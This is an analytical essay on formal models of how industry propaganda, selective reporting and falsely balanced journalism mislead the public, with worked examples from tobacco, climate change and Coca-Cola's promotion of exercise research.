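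Guessing the total wrongly is worse, and it is easy to do because scientists who favour A don't test B. If only eight of the 20 scientists tested B and five got spurious results, the evidence favours A by about 5 to 1. A reader who assumed that all 20 had tested B would count 12 studies that never took place as evidence for B, and would end up at 24 to 1 in favour of B.

Doctors who received the industry's pamphlet in 1954 had no list of studies to compare it with. Trial registers now provide such a list for many drugs.

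### Why silence can give a company away

Economists have studied a similar problem since 1981. That year, Sanford Grossman, in an article on warranties, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, each argued that a seller may be unable to profit from hiding bad news. Suppose a product has a quality grade from 1 to 5, with every grade equally likely. The seller knows the grade and can prove it or say nothing, but can't forge the proof.

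If buyers assumed that a silent seller had an average product, grade 3, then sellers with grades 4 and 5 would gain by proving their grade. That would leave grades 1 to 3 among the silent sellers, with an average of 2, so a seller with grade 3 would now gain by proving it too. The average would then fall to 1.5, and a seller with grade 2 would do the same. Only sellers with grade 1 would stay silent, and buyers would know that a silent seller had the worst product. Economists call this unravelling.

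The argument requires proof that is easy to provide and hard to fake. Buyers also have to know that the seller has the information and what the seller wants them to believe, and they have to draw the inference. A tobacco company's readers might well guess what it wants them to believe, but they usually don't know what studies it has seen. When a missing result could mean either a bad result or no study at all, the company can withhold bad results without readers being able to tell.

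In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether competition between interested parties would bring out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and knows the relevant variables and what the parties want. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is generally not enough unless the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

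This exception applies to the 20 studies if a health charity sends the reader every study that favours B and the company sends every one that favours A. She then misses only the ties, which would not change her beliefs. Even if she has never heard of selection, she reaches the same conclusion as someone who has seen all 20. This works only if both sides know about all the studies and can reach her equally well, but in the 1950s no opponent of smoking had the industry's budget for pamphlets.

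Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow describe a different kind of influence in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), in which nobody hides anything. In their best-known example, a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty, and will convict if the chance is at least 50%. A prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must report the result, whatever it is. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. When the report is incriminating, the chance of guilt is exactly 50%, so the judge convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60% of the time, despite knowing that only 30% of defendants are guilty.

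The judge always estimates the probability of guilt correctly, but the prosecutor still gets twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants. A company could gain in the same way by choosing which studies to run, even if it had to publish all of them. The tobacco propagandist gains instead because its readers misinterpret the evidence.

### Do people make the inference?

Laboratory experiments suggest that some people infer bad news from silence and many don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the unravelling argument with a game in which a sender with private information decided whether to disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld tended to vary with how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers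 were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, so withholding bad news benefited senders, who seem to have known that it would.

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports the experiment closest to the propagandist model. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants had to estimate the average of the six and could earn up to 18 euros for accuracy. Each saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding some from the other side only if needed to make up at least three.

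Participants knew this rule and the total, and had to pass a test on the instructions before starting. A person who had guessed "above 100" could therefore work out that any missing number was below 100 and would be 70 on average. A control group faced the same problem without the selection, and saw a 70 or a 130 in place of each missing number.

In one task, the six numbers averaged 110. Participants who followed their first number saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, while 50 and 90 stayed hidden. Filling in 70 for each hidden number gives the correct average of 110, while averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The control group's mean estimate was 110, and the other group's was 119.

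That mean combines two distinct ways of answering. Enke scored each participant from 0 (fully correcting for the missing numbers) to 1 (ignoring them entirely). Across three versions of the task with selected numbers, 60% of participants were best described by a score of exactly 0 or 1. Only about half of the participants answered consistently enough to have a stable type, but 87% of those were at one extreme or the other.

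If readers of the five studies the company mailed divided in the same way, some would move to odds of 17 to 1 for A and others to 24 to 1 for B, even though all knew the rule and had read the same pages. Enke's participants estimated averages rather than comparing treatments, so the exact split might well differ.

Enke also tried to find out why people ignored the missing numbers. They might have noticed the problem but found it too hard to correct, or they might never have thought about it. Three further tests point mostly to the second explanation:

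- When the computer chose at random which numbers to show, no correction for selection was needed, and participants only had to remember that the missing numbers averaged 100. Many still averaged what they could see.
- When the visible numbers were harder to add up, participants neglected the missing ones more, although working out what was missing was no harder than before.
- When the screen reminded participants to think about the numbers they couldn't see, neglect fell by about half.

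Feedback on six earlier tasks made no difference. This seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' finding that repeated feedback matters, but six tasks may have been too few.

The reminder's success is encouraging because a warning is easy to give. But it worked on people who already knew how many numbers were missing and in which direction they were skewed. Readers of a tobacco pamphlet with a warning would learn that something was missing, but not how much.

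Selection neglect also arises when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) ran an investment game in which people could learn from others' results. In such a game, people see how an investment turned out only if somebody made it. They don't see results for the investments that others sensibly turned down, so investing looks safer than it is. Barron and colleagues found strong evidence that participants neglected this selection and became too optimistic. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, presumably because they had avoided more of the bad investments.

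These results suggest that a good share of a real audience would behave like the policy makers in the tobacco model, even in conditions much more favourable than those of 1954. They don't justify the model's assumption that policy makers neglect selection completely and in every round.

### Distrust as a defence

A reader who can't correct for the company's selection could ignore the company instead. This doesn't require knowing the total or the rule, and it would work well in the model, because without the propagandist the policy makers lag only slightly behind the scientists. But the source can be hard to recognise because, as Weatherall and colleagues point out, propagandists often pose as credentialed scientists, and some do have the credentials.

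Ignoring the company is also different from rejecting the studies it cites. The five studies in the example are sound work by independent scientists and belong in any fair summary. A reader who throws out every study the industry has publicised is left with only the studies that did not favour A, which is the company's selection in reverse. If B were the worse option, she would still see, from 20 studies, an average of 15.8 more successes than failures for B, and she would become confident that B was better.

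Another common defence is to trust people less when they disagree with you. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) models how this affects a scientific community, using the long dispute over chronic Lyme disease as its example. Some doctors believe that the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and that long courses help. Most doctors disagree, and point to randomised trials in which long courses brought no benefit. Each side has a reason to dismiss the other's evidence, because mainstream doctors think their opponents are quacks, and their opponents think mainstream researchers are influenced by industry. Suspicion of industry helps to keep this dispute going, although it would have served the public well in the tobacco case.

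The model is Zollman's complete network with one change. A scientist who hears from a colleague is less sure that the reported result is real if their beliefs are far apart. She updates by Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence. In the simpler of the two versions they tested, the rule reduces to this:

new credence = dm × old credence + (1 − dm) × the credence that Bayes' rule would give

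Here d is the distance between the two scientists' credences, and m sets how quickly trust falls as that distance grows. Once dm reaches 1, a scientist ignores her colleague completely. Suppose m is 2 and a scientist with a credence of 0.3 hears that a colleague has had 7 successes in 10 trials. Bayes' rule would raise her credence to 0.49. If the colleague's credence is 0.6, then dm is 0.6 and her credence rises only to 0.38. If the colleague's credence is 0.8 or more, hers doesn't change.

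Small differences in belief can therefore grow into large ones. The confident scientist gets good results and becomes more confident. The doubter also becomes more confident, but by less, so the difference between them grows and she discounts the next result more heavily. Eventually, she may ignore the other scientist's results altogether.

O'Connor and Weatherall ran the model with 2 to 20 scientists and a wide range of settings. Half the runs ended in stable polarization, with some scientists almost certain of the truth and the rest stuck on the worse option. In 40% of runs the scientists agreed on the truth, and in 10% they agreed on the falsehood. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against reading much into these percentages, which depend on the settings they chose. The clearer result is that more distrust left more scientists with the false belief. Even when m was 1, too low for polarization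 to last, distrust made agreement take two or three times as long.

In the other version, scientists who disagree strongly enough with a colleague treat that colleague's report as evidence against what it appears to show. O'Connor and Weatherall claim that such rules are widespread and that scientists can justify them, but not that either rule is rational for an individual. One justification is that a colleague who has reached the wrong conclusion before may well be careless.

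This kind of distrust would probably backfire for a policy maker facing a propagandist. If she starts with a credence of 0.25 and an m of 2, she ignores everybody above 0.75, which soon includes most of the scientists. She would still fully trust a company spokesman who seems to share her doubts. Neither paper simulates this combination, but it follows from the rule. The t-test that Holman and Bruner gave their doctors has a related weakness, since it also compares sources with what the doctor already believes.

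Readers would do better to base their distrust on how a source chose what to report, whether or not they agree with the source. To judge that, they need to know how many results the source had and what rule it used to choose which to report, or at least have a second source that chose differently.

### Are the policy makers rational?

The policy makers do the arithmetic of each study correctly, but they always assume that the sample is fair. Every round gives them more evidence against this assumption, because the propagandist never sends them a study that favours B, but they don't revise it.

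A rational reader needs only a little suspicion to protect herself. Suppose she knows there are 20 studies, and thinks there is a 90% chance that the five she sees were picked at random and a 10% chance that a company sent every study that favoured A. If B were better, five random studies would all favour A only about once in 800 times, but a company with all 20 would find exactly five that favoured A about once in five times. Seeing the results therefore makes her think it much more likely that a company chose the studies. She ends up at about even odds between A and B, instead of the 17 to 1 for A she would reach if she were sure the studies were picked at random.

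There is also a limit on how badly selected evidence can mislead someone who understands how it reaches her. Suppose B is better, but a policy maker starts with a credence of only 0.25 that it is. To become 99% certain of A, she would need evidence at least 33 times as probable if A is better as if B is better. By a standard result in probability, the chance that she ever sees such evidence is at most 1 in 33, or about 3%, whatever rule the propagandist follows. In many of Weatherall and colleagues' settings, by contrast, near-certainty in the falsehood was the normal result.

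The models show that people who weigh every study correctly but take the sample at face value can become certain of something false through selection. They don't show that selection can routinely do this to a fully rational audience. If such an audience doesn't know how many studies were done or what rule was used to select them, selection can still keep it uncertain, which may be enough for a company that wants to delay regulation.

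Weatherall and colleagues partly concede the point in their conclusion. They credit David Manheim with the suggestion that policy makers could change how they update their beliefs to allow for filtered evidence, and they leave the question of how and when this would help to future work. They also warn, citing the polarization model, that sensible-looking rules for handling unreliable sources can do harm.

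## Climate change: a contrarian minority and balanced reporting

The tobacco companies paid to publicise favourable studies. A dissenting minority can gain influence without paying if journalists give its few results as much space as the majority's. About 97% of experts agree that greenhouse gas emissions are changing the climate, yet in 2016 fewer than 70% of Americans knew that most scientists agreed.

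*Influence and seepage* (Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues, 2019) models how a minority that resists the evidence might affect both scientists and the public. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of the Tobacco Strategy, is a co-author.

### Learning from the temperature record

The agents in this model learn from real measurements, the average global surface temperature for each year from 1950 to 2017. There are 1,000 scientists and contrarians in total, and some simulations add 1,000 members of the public. Everyone starts with a credence of only 1% that the climate is changing. Each simulated year runs as follows:

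1. Each scientist or contrarian fits a straight line through the most recent temperatures. Scientists usually look back 15 years. Contrarians look back three, like the campaigners who announce that warming has stopped after a few cool years.
2. She turns the slope of the line, β, into evidence. Her odds that the climate is changing grow by a factor of 10^(β − S), where S is her bias. Scientists have an S of 0 and contrarians an S of 0.015.
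3. Five times a year, she hears the slope that another scientist or contrarian has calculated. She applies her own bias to it and updates again.
4. Members of the public see no data. Five times a year, each one hears a scientist's or contrarian's interpretation, meaning the factor from step 2 with any bias already included, and multiplies her odds by it.

If the temperature rises by an illustrative 0.015 degrees a year, each update multiplies a scientist's odds by 10^0.015, or 1.035. With six updates a year, her credence goes from 1% to 50% in about 22 years. A contrarian subtracts 0.015 from the same slope and gets a factor of exactly 1, so her credence stays the same however long the warming continues.

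When Lewandowsky and colleagues ran the model without contrarians, the scientists were almost certain of climate change by about 2000, and the public followed after a delay. Scientists who looked back only three years also became convinced, though their beliefs fluctuated more. Picking short periods was therefore not enough to keep anybody in denial, but agents with a bias of 0.015 never accepted climate change.

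### Seepage into science

"Seepage" is the idea that contrarian arguments can influence scientists who reject them. In 2015, *Seepage*, by Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues, proposed that scientists are susceptible for psychological reasons, even while rebutting an argument they know to be false. Lewandowsky told Inside Climate News that one sign of this is that researchers often play down future risks because they fear being called alarmist.

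The main example is the "pause", a decade or so of apparently slower warming after 1998. Contrarians claimed that warming had stopped. There is little or no statistical evidence of a significant slowdown. Scientists nevertheless published more than 200 papers about the pause, and some of these treated it as a challenge to the mainstream view.

To look for seepage in the model, Lewandowsky and colleagues made 3%, 10% or 20% of the 1,000 agents contrarians. The contrarians sent a share of messages proportional to their numbers, twice that share, or half of all messages. Scientists reached the right consensus in all nine combinations, but they took longer than they did without contrarians in every combination except the most realistic one, with 3% contrarians heard in proportion to their numbers. During the years of the supposed pause, the effect was clear only when contrarians sent at least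 20% of the messages.

Contrarians in the model send other scientists the slope itself, before applying their bias, so the delay comes from real trends in real data. The short periods may not be the only cause, because the contrarians also used a different temperature record from the scientists. That record leaves out much of the fast-warming Arctic, and in the first simulation it slowed the consensus even without contrarians. The model shows that contrarians could delay a consensus, but it doesn't test the psychological explanation from 2015 because it doesn't include scientists' fear of being called alarmist.

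The scientists recover because new temperature readings arrive every year whatever anyone believes, whereas trials of B stop when scientists lose confidence in it. Lewandowsky and colleagues contrast this recovery with other work on committed minorities, which found that a minority of 10% can reverse a majority's opinion in theory, and that it takes about 25% in experiments.

### When the public hears both sides equally

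The public was more vulnerable than the scientists. If contrarians got attention in proportion to their numbers, the public eventually agreed with the scientists, even when 20% of the voices were contrarian. If contrarians sent half of the messages, the public was still unconvinced in 2017. Lewandowsky and colleagues think the second condition best matches the United States, where about 70% of people believed at the time that the planet was warming.

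A rough calculation, not in the paper, suggests that giving contrarians equal attention mostly slows the rise in the public's credence. When warming is 0.015 degrees a year, a contrarian's message has no effect on credence, so it does harm mainly by taking the place of a scientist's. A member of the public who hears only scientists reaches a credence of 50% in about 27 years. She needs about 33 years if a fifth of the messages come from contrarians, and about 53 if half do. The planet has warmed steadily only since about 1970, so a simulation that stops in 2017 ends before 53 years have passed. Before 1970, when there was little warming, contrarian messages lowered the public's credence.

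Korf and O'Connor describe this model, like the tobacco model, as one in which agents mislead the public by selecting from real data. That fits what the contrarians tell scientists, but their statements to the public also include their bias, so they distort the data as well as select from it.

The simulation's comparison between proportional and equal attention is more useful than its dates, which deserve little weight. The rule that turns a slope into evidence is a convenient assumption, not derived from the statistics of temperature. A scientist with a 15-year window also uses each measurement in 15 successive trends and updates on each trend six times, so she can count one year's temperature 90 times. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated public changed its mind much later than real Americans, whose acceptance of climate change was about the same when the paper came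 out as it had been 20 years before.

### The journalist who reports one result for each side

From 1949 to 1987, the US Federal Communications Commission's Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to present controversial topics of public interest in a balanced way, which in practice meant giving the different sides roughly equal time. Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used the policy to insist on publicity for research that suited it.

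Weatherall and colleagues tested the effect of such a rule by replacing the propagandist in their tobacco model with a journalist. The journalist sees the results of all the scientists and has no wish to mislead. Policy makers now hear only from the journalist, who shares two results each round, one chosen at random from those that favour A and one from those that favour B. If no result favours one side that round, the journalist repeats the one from the round before. A single spurious result can therefore appear in the news again and again. (If no result has ever favoured that side, the journalist shares only one.)

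They compared this journalist with one who shares two results picked at random and one who shares everything. The comparison covered 27 combinations of community size (6, 10 and 20 scientists), p_B (0.55, 0.6 and 0.7) and trials per study (5, 10 and 20). Balanced reporting never improved the policy makers' beliefs, and in many settings it made those beliefs much less accurate when the scientists reached consensus. The effect was stronger in complete networks than in cycles, where scientists agree more slowly and policy makers have more time to learn.

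Policy makers still moved towards the truth whenever the scientists did. The journalist reports equal numbers of results for each side, but the results that favour B are stronger on average because B is better. With p_B = 0.55 and ten trials per study, a study that favours B has about 3.6 more successes than failures on average, while one that favours A has about 3.0 more failures than successes. Each balanced pair therefore moves a policy maker slightly towards B. The table applies this arithmetic, which is not in the paper, to 20 scientists all testing B and a policy maker with a starting credence of 0.25.

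| What the journalist shares each round | Average surplus of successes | Average rounds to reach 0.5 | Average rounds to reach 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result for each side | 0.5 | 10 | 54 |
| Two results at random | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| All 20 results | 20 | 1 | 2 |

The rule does much less damage when the problem is easy. With p_B = 0.7 and 20 trials per study, one average balanced pair raises the policy maker's credence from 0.25 to about 0.98.

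So an honest journalist delays the public in reaching the right conclusion but, unlike the most effective propagandist, doesn't convince it of something false. Weatherall and colleagues also modeled a journalist who reports only surprising results. This sometimes led policy makers to the wrong conclusion, but the outcome depended so much on the size of the studies that the researchers considered it ambiguous.

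### Extreme, exaggerated and balanced stories

In *The Best Paper You'll Read Today* (2023), Mohseni, O'Connor and Weatherall returned to surprising news with a different kind of model. Its readers are trying to learn the usual size of something and how much it varies, for example how severe hurricane seasons are, rather than choosing between two options.

The true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Zero is the neutral point, the value that society regards as normal, but the true average may be higher. If climate change has made hurricanes worse, for example, the true average might be 1 while people still think of 0 as an ordinary season. The model includes three reporting practices:

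- Hyperbole multiplies every value by a number h, so with h = 2 a season of 1.5 becomes a season of 3.
- Extremity bias leaves out every season that is closer to the neutral point than some distance e.
- Fair reporting pairs each season above the neutral point with one below it.

Readers see 1,000 reports and fit a bell curve to them. They take the reports as a fair sample, so they neglect selection just as the policy makers in the tobacco model do. If journalists report everything, readers learn the truth. The next table gives the average and spread of the reports when the true average is 1, with h = 2 and e = 1. (The figures are calculated from the model's definitions and do not come from the paper.)

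| Reporting practice | Average of the reports | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, accurately | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hyperbole | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Extremity bias | 1.66 | 0.88 |
| Fair reporting | 0.38 | 1.11 |
| Hyperbole and fair reporting | 0.76 | 2.22 |
| Extremity bias and fair reporting | 0.21 | 1.66 |

Hyperbole and extremity bias make hurricane seasons seem worse than they are, while fair reporting makes them seem milder. In the simulations, fair reporting never helped on its own, but it reduced readers' average error overall because it offset the other two practices. That average depends on how many simulated settings included exaggeration, and Mohseni and colleagues warn against taking the exact correlations too seriously.

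The three practices distort the average of the reports only when the neutral point is wrong. If the average season were 0, the reports would average 0 under all three. Mohseni and colleagues therefore suspect a vicious circle, in which a public that is wrong about what is normal gets more misleading news, which keeps it wrong. They did not simulate it, because the neutral point in their model is fixed.

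Balanced reporting looks worse in this model than in the journalist model. In the journalist model, a policy maker only has to decide whether B is better, and she eventually reaches the right answer because the balanced evidence still slightly favors it. Here, a reader has to estimate a quantity, and her estimate settles at 0.38 however many reports she reads. Balanced climate news could likewise leave people convinced that the planet is warming but permanently mistaken about how much.

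### Readers who ignore what they don't expect

Mohseni and colleagues then gave their readers confirmation bias, a tendency to ignore evidence that conflicts with their beliefs. The further a report is from a reader's current estimate, the less likely she is to take it into account. At the strongest setting, she accepts 32% of reports 1 unit away and 5% of those 2 units away.

Extremity bias and fair reporting now do much more harm, because each can produce two clusters of reports with few in between. Readers move towards the nearer cluster and ignore the other, so a population can split into two camps. Two readers who start with identical beliefs can end up in opposite camps if one happens to read about severe seasons first and the other about mild ones.

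The most misleading combination was extremity bias, fair reporting and confirmation bias. In the example above, only about 4% of the reports are of unusually mild seasons with extremity bias alone, and fair reporting raises this to 50%. A reader who expects seasons of about −1 accepts a typical mild report 71% of the time and a typical severe one 0.5% of the time, so balanced news keeps giving her evidence for a badly wrong belief.

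Hyperbole didn't split readers in this way, although it still made their estimates less accurate. It also failed to win over sceptics who underestimate a real danger, because exaggeration spreads the reports so widely that everybody can find some to agree with. Hyperbole is the only one of the three practices that involves saying anything false, but it wasn't the most harmful when readers were biased.

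The model's readers never notice that the news they see doesn't follow a bell curve, and they never become confused. Real people often report feeling more uncertain when they are shown conflicting experts, an effect the model leaves out. Mohseni and colleagues present their results as hypotheses for others to test.

### False balance in real coverage

Critics call it "false balance" when journalists treat two sides as equals although the evidence strongly favours one. The Fairness Doctrine can't fully explain this practice, since the doctrine applied only to broadcasters and ended in 1987. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite a study of leading American news media by Boykoff and Boykoff, which found that more than half of climate coverage from 1988 to 2002 balanced scientific and contrarian views. In a later study, 17% of media articles on climate change in 2011 and 2012 cited contrarians. The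 two studies measured different things, so the fall may be smaller than it looks.

*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* reports a 2017 experiment in which falsely balanced articles about climate change lowered readers' estimates of how many scientists agree about it. Explaining false balance to readers beforehand protected them from this effect. Telling them how many scientists agree worked even better, although in another experiment misinformation had cancelled out the benefit of that message. An earlier study by McCright and colleagues found that balanced articles also lowered acceptance of climate change and support for cutting emissions. Misinformation affected conservatives most and had no effect on liberals.

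These experiments support the general claim that balanced reporting misleads, but the models leave out the mechanism. Real readers seem to infer what scientists think from the number of voices on each side, while the simulated readers learn from results and take no account of how many scientists hold each view. The warning's success also fits Enke's finding that a reminder about missing information reduced selection neglect.

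Journalists still use balanced reporting. According to the 2026 review *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, when the US President warned about paracetamol and autism in September 2025, news coverage presented his warnings and scientists' rebuttals as two equally valid sides.

### Why dissent still needs a hearing

Minority views in science are sometimes right. A rule that kept the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers out of the journals, for example, would have made it harder for scientists to correct their mistake in rejecting it.

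Korf and O'Connor describe a 2024 model by Matthew Coates that supports this worry. In the model, scientists face a two-armed bandit problem and learn from a journal, which either publishes results at random or hides dissent by rejecting any result that all its reviewers think supports the wrong theory. Hiding dissent usually made the community more likely to settle on the worse option, because fewer scientists kept testing the unpopular one. Hiding dissent did no harm once the community had tested both options extensively. It was usually harmful even when one agent worked for industry, since the community could adopt the industry's view early and then reject the evidence against it.

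The scientists in Coates's model cannot recognise a dishonest dissenter. As Korf and O'Connor point out, the doctors in Holman and Bruner's model often learned to ignore the company, so real scientists might be able to hide bad dissent more selectively. Whether anyone should suppress dissent on those grounds is a separate question.

Coates's argument is about what scientists read. Scientists need to hear about unpopular options because they decide what to test next. The public doesn't run the tests, so giving it an equal mix of views adds nothing to what science discovers. The best argument for balance in the news is that some outlets report only one side. Mohseni and colleagues didn't model such outlets, but they expect a fairness requirement to improve the beliefs of people who rely on them.

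Journalists can report dissent without giving it half the space. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) describes an approach that weights each position by the evidence for it. A broadcaster could invite more scientists who share the consensus view than people who reject it, or warn the audience about false balance before a debate. A journalist following this approach in the 1960s would have told readers that most doctors rejected the bacterial theory of ulcers. The doctors were wrong, but the report would have been accurate, and readers would at least have known that the theory existed.

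## Coca-Cola and exercise: accurate research that shifts the blame

The tobacco companies' pamphlet was mostly about smoking, but a company can also protect its product with accurate research on something else. In *Industrial Distraction*, O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) define this practice as funding or publicising research, often accurate, that draws attention away from a product's harm. Their main example is Coca-Cola, which has spent decades promoting research on how exercise affects health and weight. The Union of Concerned Scientists criticised the campaign in 2017 without accusing anyone of fraud or bad research. It worried that even good science on exercise could shift the blame for obesity from sugary drinks to inactivity.

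### How Coca-Cola promoted exercise

In the 1990s, critics blamed sugary drinks for rising obesity in the United States and called for taxes on them. Greenhalgh's *Big Food's Corporate Science Takes Firm Hold in China* (2024), which summarises her book *Soda Science*, reports that Coca-Cola recruited academics who argued that exercise, rather than eating less, should be the main solution. Few experts accept this view. FoodAnthro's *Protecting industrial food profits by re-shaping science* (2025) describes how the company worked partly through the International Life Sciences Institute, a non-profit that food companies fund. In China, seemingly independent scientific groups persuaded health officials to concentrate on exercise, according to *SODA SCIENCE*, a review of the book in *Pacific Affairs*.

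Coca-Cola also spent $1.5 million to create the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of scientists who presented obesity as an imbalance between the energy people take in and the energy they use. In July 2014, Rhona Applebaum, the company's chief health and science officer, emailed the plan for the network to a few academics. The campaign group US Right to Know later obtained it through a freedom of information request, and Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues (2018), in *Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community*, analysed it. (One of them works for the campaign group.)

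In the plan, Coca-Cola described the science of energy balance as a "weapon" in a "growing war between the public health community and private industry". It wanted the network to be seen as an "honest broker", to teach journalists and policy makers about energy balance, and to get its scholars onto government panels. Applebaum had already told two of the academics that Coca-Cola needed to be "hands-off". The *New York Times* revealed the funding in August 2015, and the network later disbanded.

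Coca-Cola paid for much more research than this. Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018), in *Coca-Cola*, found 389 journal articles from 2008 to 2016 in a database that acknowledged money from the company or certain subsidiaries. More than half were mainly about energy balance, physical activity, diabetes or obesity. One scientist who helped create the network had received about $5.4 million to study energy balance. Coca-Cola published lists of the researchers it had supported, but they were incomplete. Even after Serôdio and colleagues checked with the articles' authors, 128 articles that acknowledged the company's money still had no author on the lists.

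The company also influenced what scientists discussed at conferences. In *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health*, Wood, Ruskin and Sacks (2020) studied five email exchanges about the 2012 and 2014 congresses. In a talking-points memo for the 2012 congress, Coca-Cola denied any involvement in choosing topics or speakers. But Applebaum encouraged two scientists the company had funded to propose talks on behaviour change and energy balance, and both spoke on those subjects. She and the chairman of the 2014 congress also agreed to hold a session on a childhood obesity study that Coca-Cola sponsored, "as part of our sponsorship agreement". Five exchanges are a small sample, and the scientists might have chosen the same subjects anyway, but the emails contradict the memo.

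So the campaign, unlike the research itself, was not entirely accurate. A leader of the network also claimed that there was "virtually no compelling evidence" that fast food and sugary drinks contribute to obesity, although there was plenty. O'Connor and Freeborn note that Coca-Cola promoted many scientists who already favoured its message, so this is also a case of industrial selection.

### Asbestos, sugar and fat

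Tobacco companies had used distraction earlier, promoting research on other causes of lung disease, including asbestos, air pollution and early marriage. Freeborn told Northeastern Global News, in *Big business uses factual research to mislead the public, Northeastern study finds*, that some of this work had improved our understanding of the harms of asbestos. He still called the tactic "outright deceit", because the companies knew that tobacco was dangerous and that the research would distract people.

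The sugar industry's history is more disputed. In 2016, Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz used internal documents to argue that the industry had influenced research on heart disease. In 1965, the Sugar Research Foundation, an industry body, secretly funded a review that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1967. According to *In defense of sugar*, the review emphasised doubts about the evidence against sugar and overstated the certainty of the evidence against saturated fat.

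David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer replied in 2018 with an article asking whether there had ever really been a "sugar conspiracy". According to O'Connor and Freeborn, Johns and Oppenheimer argued that the sugar industry had funded mainstream scientists doing high-quality work, and that there is little evidence the money affected the research. Meanwhile, egg and dairy groups were funding research on the link between sugar and heart disease.

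Even if Johns and Oppenheimer are right about the quality of the research, the industry could still have used it as a distraction, because good research can distract too. The charge against the 1967 review is more serious, since a review that judges two hypotheses by different standards is itself biased. The industry's long relationship with some of these scientists is weaker evidence than it might seem. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* traces undisclosed payments to the review's senior author back to 1944, but one of the early projects was about tooth decay, not heart disease.

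The rat study called Project 259 is better evidence of misconduct. It suggested that sugar might raise both blood fats and levels of an enzyme associated with bladder cancer. The foundation ended the project without publishing the results, according to *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia*. It hid unfavourable results, as the antidepressant makers did, but that doesn't show whether the research on fat was sound.

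### How one cause explains away another

O'Connor and Freeborn ask how one rational person should change her mind, rather than simulating a community of learners. They represent her beliefs with a Bayesian network, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table that gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes.

Their first example has two arrows, one from a high pollen count to sneezing and one from a cold to sneezing. The probability of sneezing is 0.1 with neither cause, 0.8 with either one alone and 0.9 with both. Suppose a woman thinks that each cause has a 50% chance of being present. If she starts sneezing, her credence that she has a cold should rise to 0.65. If she then learns that the pollen count is high, her credence should fall to 0.53, because pollen could account for the sneezing without a cold. This effect is called explaining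 away.

The obesity example uses the same probabilities, but the two possible causes are now sugary drinks and inactivity. A policy maker starts with a credence of 0.6 that sugary drinks lead to obesity and 0.4 that inactivity does, and treats the two claims as independent. The last column of the table shows her starting credence in each combination multiplied by the probability that obesity would rise if that combination were true.

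| Do sugary drinks lead to obesity? | Does inactivity? | Starting credence | Probability that obesity rises | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.216 |
| Yes | No | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.288 |
| No | Yes | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.128 |
| No | No | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.024 |

1. She learns that obesity has risen. The products add up to 0.656, and the two rows in which drinks are a cause add up to 0.504. Her credence that drinks lead to obesity rises to 0.504/0.656, or about 0.77.
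2. Research confirms that inactivity leads to obesity, which rules out the second and fourth rows. Her credence in drinks falls to 0.216/(0.216 + 0.128), or about 0.63.

Her credence in drinks has fallen although the research in the second step had nothing to do with drinks.

This happens only if she knows, or at least has good evidence, that obesity has risen. Otherwise, the news about inactivity would leave her credence in drinks at 0.6. In their main text, O'Connor and Freeborn say that explaining away occurs as long as the two causes are independent, are the only ones possible and always make the effect more likely. That is slightly too loose. A footnote gives the exact condition, where U is the rise in obesity:

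P(U | both causes) / P(U | drinks only) < P(U | inactivity only) / P(U | neither)

In other words, inactivity must make a smaller proportional difference when drinks are already a cause. Here inactivity multiplies the probability by 1.1 if drinks are a cause and by 8 if they aren't, so the condition holds easily. It fails for causes that produce the effect only together, such as a gas leak and a spark. After an explosion, evidence of a leak makes a spark more likely. Causes may also be correlated, for instance if people who drink a lot of soda tend to exercise less. O'Connor and Freeborn acknowledge that this would require a more complex model.

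In a second version, the policy maker revises her estimates of how strong the causes are. She is 80% sure that people consume a lot of sugary drinks and 80% sure that they are inactive, which puts the probability of a rise in obesity at 0.836. Research then leads her to conclude that inactivity is a stronger cause than she thought. If the overall probability has to stay at 0.836, her estimate of the chance that drinks alone would raise obesity must fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

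This version is less convincing because the result depends on what she holds fixed. She could keep her estimate for drinks at 0.8 and conclude instead that a rise in obesity was more likely than she had thought (0.884). O'Connor and Freeborn accept that the problem has no single answer without assumptions about what stays fixed.

### Is the lower credence a mistake?

One objection is that if inactivity really does contribute to obesity, accurate research on it should improve people's beliefs. O'Connor and Freeborn reply that the audience hears too much about inactivity and too little about drinks, and that companies pick causes the public isn't already thinking about to prevent effective policy. They add that companies can use false claims in the same way, and that the media often exaggerate scientific results. These last two points are true, but they don't answer the objection when the research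 is accurate and people understand it correctly.

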